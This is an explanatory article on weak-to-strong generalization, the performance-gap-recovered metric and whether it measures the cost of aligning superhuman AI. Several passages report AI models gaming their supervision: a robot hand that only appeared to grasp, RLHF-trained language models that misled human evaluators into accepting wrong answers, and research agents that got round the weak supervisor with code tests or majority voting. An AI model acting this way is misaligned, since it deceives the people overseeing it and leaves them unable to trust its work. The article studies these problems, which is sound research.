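# Performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong experiments as a measure of alignment cost

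## Supervising a more capable model, and the costs of alignment

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Most alignment methods depend at some point on a person judging whether a system's output is good. Many researchers expect trouble once systems become more capable than the people judging them. Since 2023, some have studied this problem by using a less capable model in place of the human judge. They train a more capable model on the weaker model's labels, then measure how much of the capable model's advantage remains. They call the remaining share the performance gap recovered. One can read the lost share as an estimate of what it would cost to align AI that outperforms people.

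### How human judgement enters training

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, mostly from the web, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model does little more than continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, named George W. Bush and then continued with an executive order, a gambling law and some remarks about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, gave his name and the dates of his presidency in two sentences.

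Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In its simplest form, each example has a label, the output that the developer counts as correct. The label is one word for a yes-or-no task, or a whole answer, often written by a person, for an assistant. The model learns to predict the label token by token. This training has no separate source of truth, so a wrong label pushes the model towards the wrong output.

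For many tasks nobody can write the ideal answer, though most people would know a good one if they saw it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual method here. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked it out on simulated robots and Atari games. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. From the choices they trained a reward model, a network that gives behaviour a numerical score. The score has to predict the choices: if the model gives clip A a total of R(A) and clip B a total of R(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

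exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an option that scores one point higher is preferred about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then adjusts the system so that its behaviour earns higher scores.

The reward model is used because people are too slow to rate everything a model does in training. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot needed about 70 hours of experience to learn a backflip, but only about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The reward model scored the rest of the robot's behavior.

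Five years later, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which the team used for fine-tuning, and ranked model outputs, which the team used to train a reward model. The last stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to those of the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

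RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as one on the answer to a maths problem. Where such a check exists, nobody has to judge each answer. Developers still need RLHF for qualities that are hard to test formally, which often include whether a long piece of work does what its user wanted.

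Training on human feedback is limited by what the evaluators can judge. OpenAI saw this early on, when a simulated robot hand trained to grasp an object learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Someone noticed the problem, so the team was able to fix it by adding lines to the picture that helped evaluators judge depth.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect in language models. They trained models of 7 billion parameters on reading comprehension and programming, then asked people to mark the answers as right or wrong, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators accepted wrong answers 24.1 percentage points more often in reading comprehension and 18.3 points more often in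 programming. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. The mechanism is general, though, because reinforcement learning increases whatever the reward model scores highly. If that includes persuasive mistakes, training produces more of them.

### Work that people cannot check

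With more time, Wen's evaluators might well have caught most of the errors. Supervision is harder when a competent person could not judge the work even without time pressure. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People would have to judge whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly and whether it is safe to run. If they cannot do so reliably, their labels will contain errors, and a reward model trained on those labels will learn some of the errors. Nobody knows how a model far more capable than its labellers would behave after such training.

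*Weak-to-strong generalization*, OpenAI's 2023 announcement of the paper, describes humans as "weak supervisors" relative to more capable models. Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's team on aligning superhuman AI, made a similar point some months earlier in Daniel Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He expected RLHF to stop working at scale because it "fundamentally assumes that humans really understand what the system is doing".

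In 2023, a million lines of model-written code was a thought experiment. In 2026 Anthropic described a real case, in which the engineer Jarred Sumner used its coding agent to move Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The agent produced a million lines in under two weeks. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that much of the rewrite came from a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5. This is a mild case of the supervision problem because engineers can compare the new program with the old one, which they couldn't do for a program written from scratch.

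Everyday practice points the same way. Someone customarily reviews a *pull request*, a proposed change to shared code, before it is merged. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61.38% of some 33,600 pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular projects had no recorded review. Of those with a review, 58.77% had reviews only from AI agents. Maintainers can read a change without commenting, so the share that nobody read is probably lower than 61.38%. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites practitioners who worry that producing a contribution now takes far less effort than reviewing it. This evidence suggests that people lack time to review code, but it does not show that they would fail to understand the code if they tried, which is the situation Burns and colleagues had in mind.

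Researchers have two broad responses to that situation. One is to strengthen the judge, which is called scalable oversight. Leike's example in the interview is a second model that writes critiques, since a person who would never have found a bug can often confirm it once a critique points to it. The other is to accept that the labels will be flawed and study whether a capable model trained on them does better than the labels would suggest, as the experiments with weak supervisors do. With either approach, alignment may have a cost.

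### The alignment tax

This cost is usually called the alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, defines it as the extra cost of an aligned AI system compared with an unaligned one, which can include developers' time, computing power or lost performance. The entry describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so there is no reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none.

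Ouyang and colleagues found an alignment tax in InstructGPT. Contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's, but after RLHF it scored lower than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. They argued that this matters because developers may not adopt a technique with a high tax, however well it aligns the model.

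Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT team, distinguished three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from around the turn of 2023. A **performance tax** is the drop in a model's performance on some ability after alignment, compared with the unaligned model. A **development tax** is the researchers' time, computing power and pay for people who give feedback that alignment requires. A **time-to-deployment tax** is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one aligned well enough to release.

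A drop in a test score is hard to compare with a salary or a month's delay, so Leike proposed converting it into computing power. Most models can do better if they produce several answers and keep the best. If the aligned model needs T% more computation at the time of use to get from Z′ back to Z, the tax is T%. For example, a model that must always write two answers and keep the better one uses twice the computation, so its tax is 100%.

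More generally, if the model needs the best of n answers on a fraction f of its tasks, the extra computation is f × (n − 1) of the original amount. Taking the best of four answers on a tenth of all tasks therefore adds 0.1 × 3, or 30%. (Leike's post gives 40%, which counts the first answer as an extra one.) The conversion leaves out the computation needed to pick the best answer and assumes there is a way to pick it. It also assumes that more attempts can recover the lost score. If the aligned model never produces a correct answer to some problem, no number of attempts will restore the score, and T has no finite value.

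The performance tax can also be negative. Leike points out that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, because it is hard to get useful work out of a base model. On that view, standard tests overstate the tax, since they don't measure how much easier the aligned model is to use. But the preference figures also leave out the legitimate requests that a more cautious model refuses.

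There are rough numbers for the development tax. Ouyang and colleagues report that fine-tuning their largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day). Reinforcement learning took 60, and pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so the two later stages together used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining. Leike guessed that the total, including staff and labellers, was 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop, and he called this estimate pretty rough. Lambert reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 5% of its computation for the model R1 on training after pretraining, and that the scale of such training has risen steeply since 2024. But much of this training makes models better at reasoning and would be worth doing even if nobody cared about alignment, so it would be wrong to count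 it all as tax.

The third tax, the time alignment adds before release, is the one most directly tied to the difficulty of checking a model's work. By Leike's account, the first InstructGPT took about nine months to go from pretrained model to release candidate. When he wrote his post, OpenAI could do the same in three because it could reuse code and data. He did not expect the trend to hold. Once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, the old procedure is no longer enough, and developers have to build a new one before they can release those models.

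How much these costs matter depends on competition. Leike argued that a company whose aligned model is worse at something will lose the customers who care about it to a rival with a similar but less aligned model. Customers can easily switch between models they reach through a programming interface, so he thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in the long run. He cited OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 as an example. It launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, though he added that the products also differed in other ways. The pressure would ease if every developer had to meet the same standard.

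A loss of performance that would be ruinous in a competitive market can also be acceptable where the aligned system has no competitor. Leike's main example is a system that does alignment research. Suppose the research needed for each new model would cost 1% of that model's development budget without an alignment tax. A 1,000% tax would add another 10% of the budget, bringing the total to 11%, which a developer might well accept. Leike thought a tax ten times larger could be tolerable in some scenarios.

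All of these figures come from models whose answers people could mostly still judge. The alignment tax may be very different for systems whose answers people can't judge, and it would be late to find that out once such systems exist. Burns and colleagues used a less capable model in place of the human supervisor, so the performance lost under weak supervision can be measured now. It remains to be seen whether developers can use that loss to predict how large the tax will be.

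## How the recovered performance gap is calculated

To measure how much weak supervision lowers performance, Burns and colleagues train models three times on the same task and compare their scores. Most of the tasks come from 22 public datasets that test reading, common sense, science and ethical judgement. They converted each dataset into yes-or-no items, many of which pair a question with one candidate answer. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) reuses the procedure with open models and gives examples from SciQ, a set of science questions. One item pairs "What forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides in air dissolve in rain?" with the answer "acid snow", so the right label is "incorrect". Correct and incorrect items are equally common, so guessing scores 50%.

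### The three training runs

The team splits a dataset in half, keeping items that share a question in the same half. It then trains a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on one half with ground-truth labels.

The supervisor predicts the answers for the other half, and its predictions become the weak labels. It labels only items it did not train on, because a model can partly memorise its training items and would label those more accurately than it could label new ones. On the language tasks, the labels are probabilities. If the supervisor gives "acid snow" a 70% chance of being correct, the student trains towards 0.7 rather than a plain yes. For chess puzzles, the label is the single move to which the supervisor gives the highest probability.

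The team trains the strong student, a larger pretrained model, on this second half with the weak labels. For the strong ceiling, they train the same pretrained model with ground-truth labels instead. They then score the supervisor, student and ceiling against ground-truth labels on a separate test set. Burns and colleagues think of the ceiling's score as "everything the strong model knows" about the task.

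The supervisor's training on the first half represents what a human supervisor has already learned. The ceiling has no such counterpart because, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, if people cannot judge a superhuman model's work, they have no ground-truth labels to train a ceiling with. Experimenters can therefore run the comparison only on tasks where somebody already knows the answers.

### The formula

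The performance gap recovered follows from the three scores:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The denominator is the strong model's full advantage over the weak one, and the numerator is the part of that advantage the student recovered. A PGR of 1, or 100%, means the student reached the ceiling despite the errors in its labels. A PGR of 0 means it scored no better than its supervisor. A student that copied all of its supervisor's answers would have a PGR of 0, but a PGR of 0 doesn't mean the student copied, since two models can have the same score and get different items wrong.

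Most results fall between 0 and 1, but PGR can fall outside that range. A negative PGR means that the student did worse than the supervisor, the model that labelled its data. This can happen when the supervisor labels unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs, then had it label photographs corrupted in 19 ways, such as by blurring. PGR was negative for 11 of the 19 corruptions.

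A PGR above 1 means that the student scored higher than the ceiling. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models, students trained with the ANCHOR method scored on average 0.11 points higher than models trained on ground-truth labels. A difference that small could be noise. A larger one would suggest that the ceiling was too low, perhaps because the student benefited from a technique that wasn't used on the ceiling model. Burns and colleagues guarded against this in one of their reward-modelling experiments by giving both the student and the ceiling model an extra round of training on the text of the task, without labels.

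Even the sign of PGR can't be known without ground-truth labels. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two artificial worlds with the same inputs and weak labels, and therefore the same trained student, but different correct answers. The student's squared error is one unit higher than the supervisor's in the first world and three units lower in the second. Putting their numbers into the formula gives a PGR of −44% in the first world and 29% in the second.

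### AlexNet as the supervisor

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues report a small image experiment that illustrates the arithmetic well. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that correctly classified 56.6% of the test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of pictures sorted into categories. The students were two newer networks, a ResNet-50 and the more capable ViT-B/8, both pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels.

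The set-up was simpler than in the language experiments because AlexNet was already trained and the team trained only a final layer on top of the fixed DINO networks. This layer turns a network's internal description of a picture into a category. They trained it on 40,000 images, labelled with AlexNet's predictions for the students and the true categories for the ceilings, and tested on 10,000 more.

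The DINO networks were pretrained on many pictures but no category labels, for ImageNet or any other classification task, so anything they learned about categories came from the pictures alone. The language models' pretraining data, by contrast, may well have included questions like the test items, along with their answers.

With the ResNet-50, the student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%:

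PGR = (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6) = 4.1 / 7.1, or about 58%

With the ViT-B/8, the student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%:

PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or about 42%

The ViT-B/8 student was more accurate than the ResNet-50 student and improved on AlexNet by nearly twice as much, but its PGR is lower because it fell further short of its ceiling. The shortfall was 10.7 points for the ViT-B/8 and 3.0 for the ResNet-50. Ranking the two by PGR would therefore put the less accurate student first.

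The two measures are linked by the size of the gap:

shortfall = (1 − PGR) × (ceiling − supervisor)

So the same PGR can also correspond to very different losses. Lang and colleagues trained Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on weak labels from two supervisors. One was GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, and the other was Qwen-1.8B. The table gives their results for plain fine-tuning on SciQ and on CosmosQA, a reading comprehension dataset, next to the image results. Scores are percentages of correct answers, and the shortfall is in percentage points.

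| Supervisor and student | Task | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, DINO ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 58% | 3.0 |
| AlexNet, DINO ViT-B/8 | ImageNet | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 42% | 10.7 |
| GPT-2, Qwen-14B | SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 93.4 | 46% | 15.5 |
| Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-14B | SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 93.4 | 45% | 5.3 |
| GPT-2, Qwen-14B | CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 89.7 | 21% | 17.7 |
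| Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-14B | CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 89.7 | 21% | 8.4 |

Replacing GPT-2 with a better supervisor cut the shortfall to about a third on SciQ and halved it on CosmosQA, but PGR barely changed on either dataset. The shortfall is the loss a user would notice, but PGR measures only how well a student does given its supervisor.

### Small gaps and missing gaps

Because PGR is a ratio, errors in the scores affect it more when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. If the gap is 8 points, a one-point error in the student's score moves PGR by 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points. A one-point error moves PGR by PGR/8 if it is in the ceiling's score and by (1 − PGR)/8 if it is in the supervisor's. At a PGR of 50%, each of these is about 6 percentage points, and if all three scores have independent errors of about a point, the combined uncertainty in PGR is around 15 percentage points.

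Even with the image experiment's fairly large test set of 10,000 pictures, an accuracy near 60% has a sampling error of about half a percentage point. That error corresponds to 7 points of PGR for the ResNet-50 and less than 3 for the ViT-B/8. All the models classified the same pictures, which cancels some of the error, but the ResNet-50's 58% is still the less certain of the two figures.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) reports much smaller gaps. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the Llama2-7B supervisor solved 5.8% of the problems and the Llama2-13B ceiling solved 7.4%. After plain fine-tuning the student solved 6.2%, for a reported PGR of 24%. When Guo and Yang kept only the labels that the supervisor gave consistently, and matched the amount of training data, the student solved 6.5% and PGR rose to 43%. PGR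 nearly doubled because the student solved three more problems per thousand, so PGR alone would make the improvement look larger than it was.

Large negative values need the same care. When Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B on GSM8K, the student scored 2.4 points below its supervisor on a gap of 1 point, so PGR was −243%. On a test of ethical common sense, a Llama2-13B student scored 67.2%, compared with 79.0% for its supervisor and a ceiling of 84.2%, so PGR was −225%. The second student fell almost five times as far below its supervisor as the first did, yet its PGR is slightly better.

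The formula fails when the supervisor scores at least as high as the ceiling. If the two scores are equal, it divides by zero. If the supervisor's score is higher, the denominator is negative and better students get lower values. Guo and Yang found two cases of a higher-scoring supervisor, both with Mistral-7B as the supervisor and Llama3-8B as the student. On the ethics test, the supervisor scored 89.4% and the ceiling 86.5%. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text, the supervisor scored 89.4% and the ceiling 89.1%.

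Guo and Yang call PGR invalid in these cases and leave the cells blank. On HellaSwag, for example, plain fine-tuning produced a student at 86.6%, worse than both other models, but its PGR would be about 930%. Their filtering method produced a student at 90.0%, better than both, and its PGR would be −200%. The HellaSwag difference of 0.3 points may be chance, but the ethics difference of 2.9 is less likely to be. Llama3-8B was not the stronger model on the ethics test even though it is newer, so a model can only be called weak or strong relative to another model on a given task.

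### Choices that change the figure

The same models can have different PGRs depending on how they are scored. Switching from accuracy to error rate doesn't change PGR, because the formula gives the same result for any score that is a straight-line function of another. Switching from squared error to its square root can change it. Suppose three models guess people's ages, and the average squared errors are 16 for the supervisor, 9 for the student and 4 for the ceiling. PGR is then 7/12, or 58%. Taking square roots, so that the errors are in years, gives 4, 3 and 2, which lowers PGR to 50% even though the predictions are the same.

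In classification, PGR can similarly depend on the metric. ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A student that ranks items well but answers "correct" too readily loses accuracy but keeps its AUC, so its PGR can be low by accuracy and high by AUC. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses excess risk, the average squared distance between a model's prediction and the noise-free true value. Lower excess risk is better, so the paper reverses the order of subtraction.

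The result also depends on how PGR is averaged over tasks. Burns and colleagues report the median PGR for their language tasks, which keeps a single task with a tiny gap from dominating the result but can also hide a failure. When Guo and Yang used Llama2-7B to supervise Llama2-13B with plain fine-tuning, the PGRs on their four tasks were 21%, 39%, −225% and 24%. The median is 22%, the mean is −35%, and the total gain in accuracy divided by the total gap is −28%. Only the median suggests that the student usually gained something. It did gain on three of the four tasks, but it lost far more on the remaining task than it gained on the other three combined.

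PGR also depends on when training stops. With unlimited data, plain fine-tuning would teach the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly, and PGR would be 0. When the supervisor is much weaker, the student's accuracy often rises at first and then falls as it learns the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues stopped training according to accuracy on held-out weak labels, which a real supervisor could also do. Stopping when accuracy on the ground-truth labels was highest would have given a PGR 10 percentage points higher than this method and 15 points higher than training to the end. They call this "cheating" because it relies on answers that the supervisor does not have. They did not stop early for chess and reward modelling, so their figures for the three kinds of task do not all use the same stopping rule.

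The ceiling also depends on its training data. Dong and colleagues train theirs on both halves of the data, so it learns from more examples than the student does. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* compares a student trained on one kind of conversation and tested on another with a ceiling trained on the second kind. Plain fine-tuning left the student 6.37 points short of that ceiling. A model trained on ground-truth labels from the first kind of conversation would still have been 5.22 points short, so weak supervision accounts for only 1.15 points. The rest comes from the change in conversation type. A single ratio against the second ceiling would have made the whole gap look like a result of the weak labels.

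### Comparison with a few ground-truth labels

PGR measures a student's gain starting from its supervisor's score, so it doesn't account for what the strong model could have done without the supervisor. For chess, Burns and colleagues also tested the strong models without fine-tuning. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model had done before training on the task. Such a student still has a positive PGR if it beats its supervisor, even though training on the weak labels made it worse.

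Dong and colleagues propose a second measure that deals with a related question. Suppose a developer has a small set of ground-truth labels and a large pile of unlabelled examples. One option is to train the weak model on the small set, let it label the pile, and train the strong model on the result. The other is to skip the weak model and train the strong one directly on the small set. The *outperforming ratio* (OPR) compares the errors of the two:

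OPR = error of the strong model trained on the small set / error of the strong student

If the ratio is above 1, the weak labels were worth using. If it is below 1, the developer would have done better, with less computation, by using the ground-truth labels directly. Calculating the ratio doesn't require a ceiling, so the large set of examples doesn't need ground-truth labels, although some are still needed for testing.

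A student can recover much of the gap and still fail this comparison. Dong and colleagues give formulas for the errors in a simplified setting, where the result depends on how much the two models' features overlap. Suppose there are 401 ground-truth labels and 10,000 weak ones, and the supervisor relies on 200 features and the student on 100, with an overlap of 90. If the supervisor's error is 1, the student's is 0.46 and the ceiling's is about 0.01, leaving out a small term for what the features cannot capture, so PGR is 55%. But the strong model trained directly on the 401 labels has an error of 0.33, so OPR is 0.73, and training on the weak labels gave a worse model. With an overlap of 10, the student's error falls to 0.06, PGR rises to 95% and OPR rises to 5.6.

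Their simulations showed the same pattern. With a large overlap, the student beat its supervisor but not the strong model trained on the small set. With a small overlap, it could beat both, until the set of ground-truth labels grew large enough for direct training to overtake it. When the team estimated people's ages from photographs of faces, both PGR and OPR fell as they added ground-truth labels. Extra labels make every model more accurate, so a falling PGR does not mean here that the students are getting worse.

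In the original protocol, a student that falls short of the ceiling is nearly certain to have an OPR below 1. The two halves of each language dataset are the same size, so a strong model trained on the supervisor's half would have as many ground-truth labels as the ceiling and should score about as well. This doesn't undermine the experiment, because the supervisor's half represents what the human supervisor knows, and the strong model is not supposed to have it. But a high PGR from this protocol is not evidence that weak labels are better than a smaller number of good ones.

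A developer could also use both kinds of label. Li and Cai prove, for a simplified type of model, that combining weak labels with ground-truth labels can beat any method that uses ground-truth labels alone. This requires few ground-truth labels relative to the complexity of the task, and a best mixture of weak labels that already captures most of the right answer.

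## The argument from lost performance to alignment cost

Burns and colleagues took the shortfall as a sign that methods like RLHF may scale poorly to superhuman models. They did not present it as a price. Leike, one of their co-authors, had defined a performance tax about a year earlier as a loss of performance "compared to an unaligned baseline". Putting the two together suggests that the strong ceiling is the unaligned baseline, the strong student is the aligned model and the shortfall is the tax. This is an inference, not a claim that Burns and colleagues or Leike made, and it needs four premises:

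1. The strong ceiling is what a developer would have if there were no supervision problem.
2. The shortfall is therefore what it costs to align the model.
3. This loss is large enough, next to the other costs of alignment, to influence what developers do.
4. Shares measured on today's pairs of models carry over to superhuman systems.

If all four premises hold, a recovery rate measured today predicts how much the developers of a superhuman system would gain by skipping alignment. Premise 4 depends on whether a small model resembles a human supervisor closely enough. Premises 1 to 3 are about what the shortfall means, so they would need a defence even if the resemblance were perfect.

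### The missing baseline

In the experiment, the student and the ceiling model differ only in the labels they were trained on, so it is fair to attribute most of the difference in their scores to the weak labels. But the experiment models a situation in which nobody has the correct labels needed to train a ceiling model. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, points out that this makes weak-to-strong generalization hard to verify.

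An alignment tax is the difference between two options that somebody could choose. If nobody can train the ceiling model because the labels are missing, a developer doesn't give it up by choosing alignment, and no rival can sell it.

Two companies might start from the same pretrained model, which can write million-line programs. The careful company wants a model that faithfully follows its users' intentions, so it trains on human judgements that it knows to be flawed, using the best available technique for learning from them. The careless company only wants sales, but its customers also want programs that do what they asked for, and it can only hire the same kind of people to judge this. If it settles for plain fine-tuning on their labels, its model may well be worse than the careful company's. Both models fall short of the ceiling, and the tax, which is the difference between them, is zero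 or negative.

Treating the ceiling as the unaligned model is also odd. On the reward-modelling task, the ceiling model learns from people's actual preferences, so it is the best aligned of the three models, as far as one can tell from the data. The experiment therefore compares good supervision with poor supervision, whereas measuring an alignment tax requires comparing an aligned model with an unaligned one.

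Leike's baseline was the pretrained model. The nearest equivalent in the experiments is the strong model before any fine-tuning, which Burns and colleagues tested in two ways. On seven of the language tasks, they prompted models with five correctly labelled examples instead of training them. For the largest models, this worked about as well as fine-tuning on ground-truth labels on many of the tasks. On chess, they gave the models no examples, and this comparison showed that training on weak labels made some students worse. That loss is a performance tax in Leike's sense, because any rival could avoid it by not fine-tuning the model, but PGR doesn't show it.

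These results show that a careless rival can get near the ceiling with little effort on some tasks. People can easily write five correct examples for those tasks, and Burns and colleagues suspect that prompting did well partly because the pretraining data contained similar questions. Neither condition is likely to hold for work beyond human ability.

### Outcomes a machine can check

On superhuman tasks, a rival is more likely to approach the ceiling if a machine can check the result. For example, people can tell that a chess engine won without understanding its moves.

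Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) shows how easily a check can replace a weak supervisor. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on raising PGR for a pair of small open models. In a coding task where the strong model had to predict whether code was correct, one agent ran the code against some tests and read off the answer. In a maths task, an agent ignored the weak supervisor and told the strong model to choose the most common answer, which was usually correct. Anthropic disqualified both entries because the point was to learn from weak supervision, but a company competing for customers would have no such rule.

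The effect on the tax depends on how much the check covers. If a program's tests covered everything its users cared about, the careful company would train on them too. Both companies could then reach the ceiling without people judging the work, so there would be no tax on that task.

Most checks cover less than that. Tests show whether a program gives the right output on the cases somebody thought to try, but they may not show whether the code contains a backdoor or whether the assistant answers honestly about it. Suppose the careless company trains only on tests and gets close to the ceiling at passing them. The careful company can train on the same tests, but it also wants secure code and honest answers, for which it has only weak labels. Its tax is whatever test performance it loses by also training for security and honesty, plus the cost of the extra work. PGR on an honesty task instead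 measures how much honesty the careful company failed to get, which the careless company doesn't have either.

The first premise does hold in one situation, when a check exists and the careful company decides not to train on it. For example, a machine can count the policies sold by an insurance sales assistant, but a model trained on that count could learn to mislead customers. A careful company might instead have people judge each conversation, and accept that the judges will miss some good sales techniques they don't understand. Its rival trains on the sales count and sells more. The difference in sales is then a true performance tax, because the rival has a better-selling model that the careful company could have had too.

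An experiment could imitate this situation by training the ceiling model on outcomes and the student on a weaker model's judgements of how those outcomes came about. In the standard experiment, both models learn the same task, the ceiling from better labels and the student from worse ones, so the result is weak evidence of what the careful company gives up.

### Lost accuracy and lost capability

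The second premise equates the shortfall with the cost of alignment, but the models in the experiments are not finished products. Burns and colleagues hope to use weak supervision to build reward models or safety classifiers, which developers could then use to align a more capable system. They did not study that step, and for reward modelling they assumed that the goal was an accurate reward model. The finished assistant would get most of its abilities from pretraining. Burns and colleagues say that the weak supervisor only needs to bring out what the strong model already knows.

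An invented example shows how a reward model's errors can shrink on the way to the product. Suppose an assistant answers 60% of questions correctly. It now writes two independent answers to each question, and a reward model picks one. Both answers are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time, so the choice matters only for the remaining 48% of questions. Suppose that the reward model picks the right answer in 70% of those cases if it is the weak supervisor, 80% if it is the student and 90% if it is the ceiling model. The assistant's final accuracy is then:

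- with the weak supervisor, 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.7 = 69.6%
- with the student, 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.8 = 74.4%
- with the ceiling model, 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.9 = 79.2%

PGR is 50% whether one uses the reward model's accuracy or the assistant's. However, the reward model's 10-point shortfall lowers the assistant's accuracy by only 4.8 points. With the student as its judge, the assistant still does 14.4 points better than with no judge, but it has to write every answer twice.

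Heavier optimization could have the opposite effect. Reinforcement learning tries far more than two answers and moves the assistant towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it overrates. A reward model that is right about 80% of ordinary pairs might be wrong about most of the strange answers this process finds, and a small shortfall in its accuracy could then badly damage the assistant. Leike's *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post about how the paper fits into OpenAI's plans, calls the robustness of such reward models an important question the team had not yet studied. Burns and colleagues also list it as an open problem. Without an answer, nobody can convert lost accuracy in a reward model into lost performance in an assistant.

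Some uses of weakly supervised models avoid the problem. Burns and colleagues suggest that people could question the weakly supervised model by hand if it is too fragile to train against. Leike suggests training the main model by some other method and using a weakly supervised reward model only to check it afterwards. In both cases, a less accurate weakly supervised model gives worse warnings, but the main model keeps all of its abilities, so the performance tax is zero whatever the PGR.

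A safety classifier's shortfall can also reflect either an alignment cost or a partial failure of alignment. Suppose a ceiling classifier wrongly blocks 5% of harmless requests and misses 5% of harmful ones, so its accuracy on a balanced test is 95%. A student scores 85%. If all of its extra mistakes are on harmless requests, it blocks 25% of them, and customers will notice that the product is less useful. If they are all on harmful requests, it misses 25% of those, so the product is less safe but just as useful, and customers with legitimate requests notice nothing. The shortfall and PGR are the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from them which has happened.

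### Full recovery at great expense

The second premise also has problems at the ends of the scale. If a method recovers the whole gap, the shortfall is zero and alignment appears to be free, however much the method cost. Anthropic's agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a chat task, but that figure leaves out the money and time they spent finding their methods, about $18,000 and 800 hours of agent time. When Anthropic tried the most effective method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement. A developer who wants full recovery on a new model may therefore have to pay for much of the search again. This spending is part of the development tax, so a PGR near 1 shows at most that the performance tax is small.

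Developers can also give up some performance to make alignment cheaper. Burns and colleagues point out that alignment would be simpler and cheaper today if GPT-4 could learn to follow instructions from GPT-3-level supervision, with no people involved. A developer might accept a shortfall of a point or two to avoid most of its human labelling. PGR would then be below 1, but the total cost of alignment would have fallen.

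### No recovery, and no lost sales

Suppose an insurer's clerks sort claims correctly 90% of the time, and a model trained on their decisions also gets 90%, 7 points below the ceiling of 97%. The PGR is 0, but the developer loses no sales if the insurer only wants its claims sorted as well as the clerks sort them, faster and for less money.

The insurer might not be able to tell that a better model was better. If its staff cannot judge work above their own level, inspecting a sample of decisions will not persuade them to pay more for the model that gets 97%. A rival would need to show a result they could recognize without judging each decision, such as fewer decisions overturned on appeal. So the shortfall matters commercially where results become visible later, even though people couldn't have judged the work at the time. Those results could also serve as training labels, though perhaps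 slow and noisy ones, which would make the ceiling easier to reach than it seemed.

The developer in this example does waste something, because it could have built a smaller model if one no better than the clerks is enough. This suggests a way to price lost performance even when a developer loses no customers.

### Converting a shortfall into training compute

The third premise is about size, so testing it requires measuring the shortfall in the same unit as the other costs of alignment. Leike's conversion into extra computation at inference doesn't help much here, because it relies on picking the best of several answers, which a weak supervisor struggles to do.

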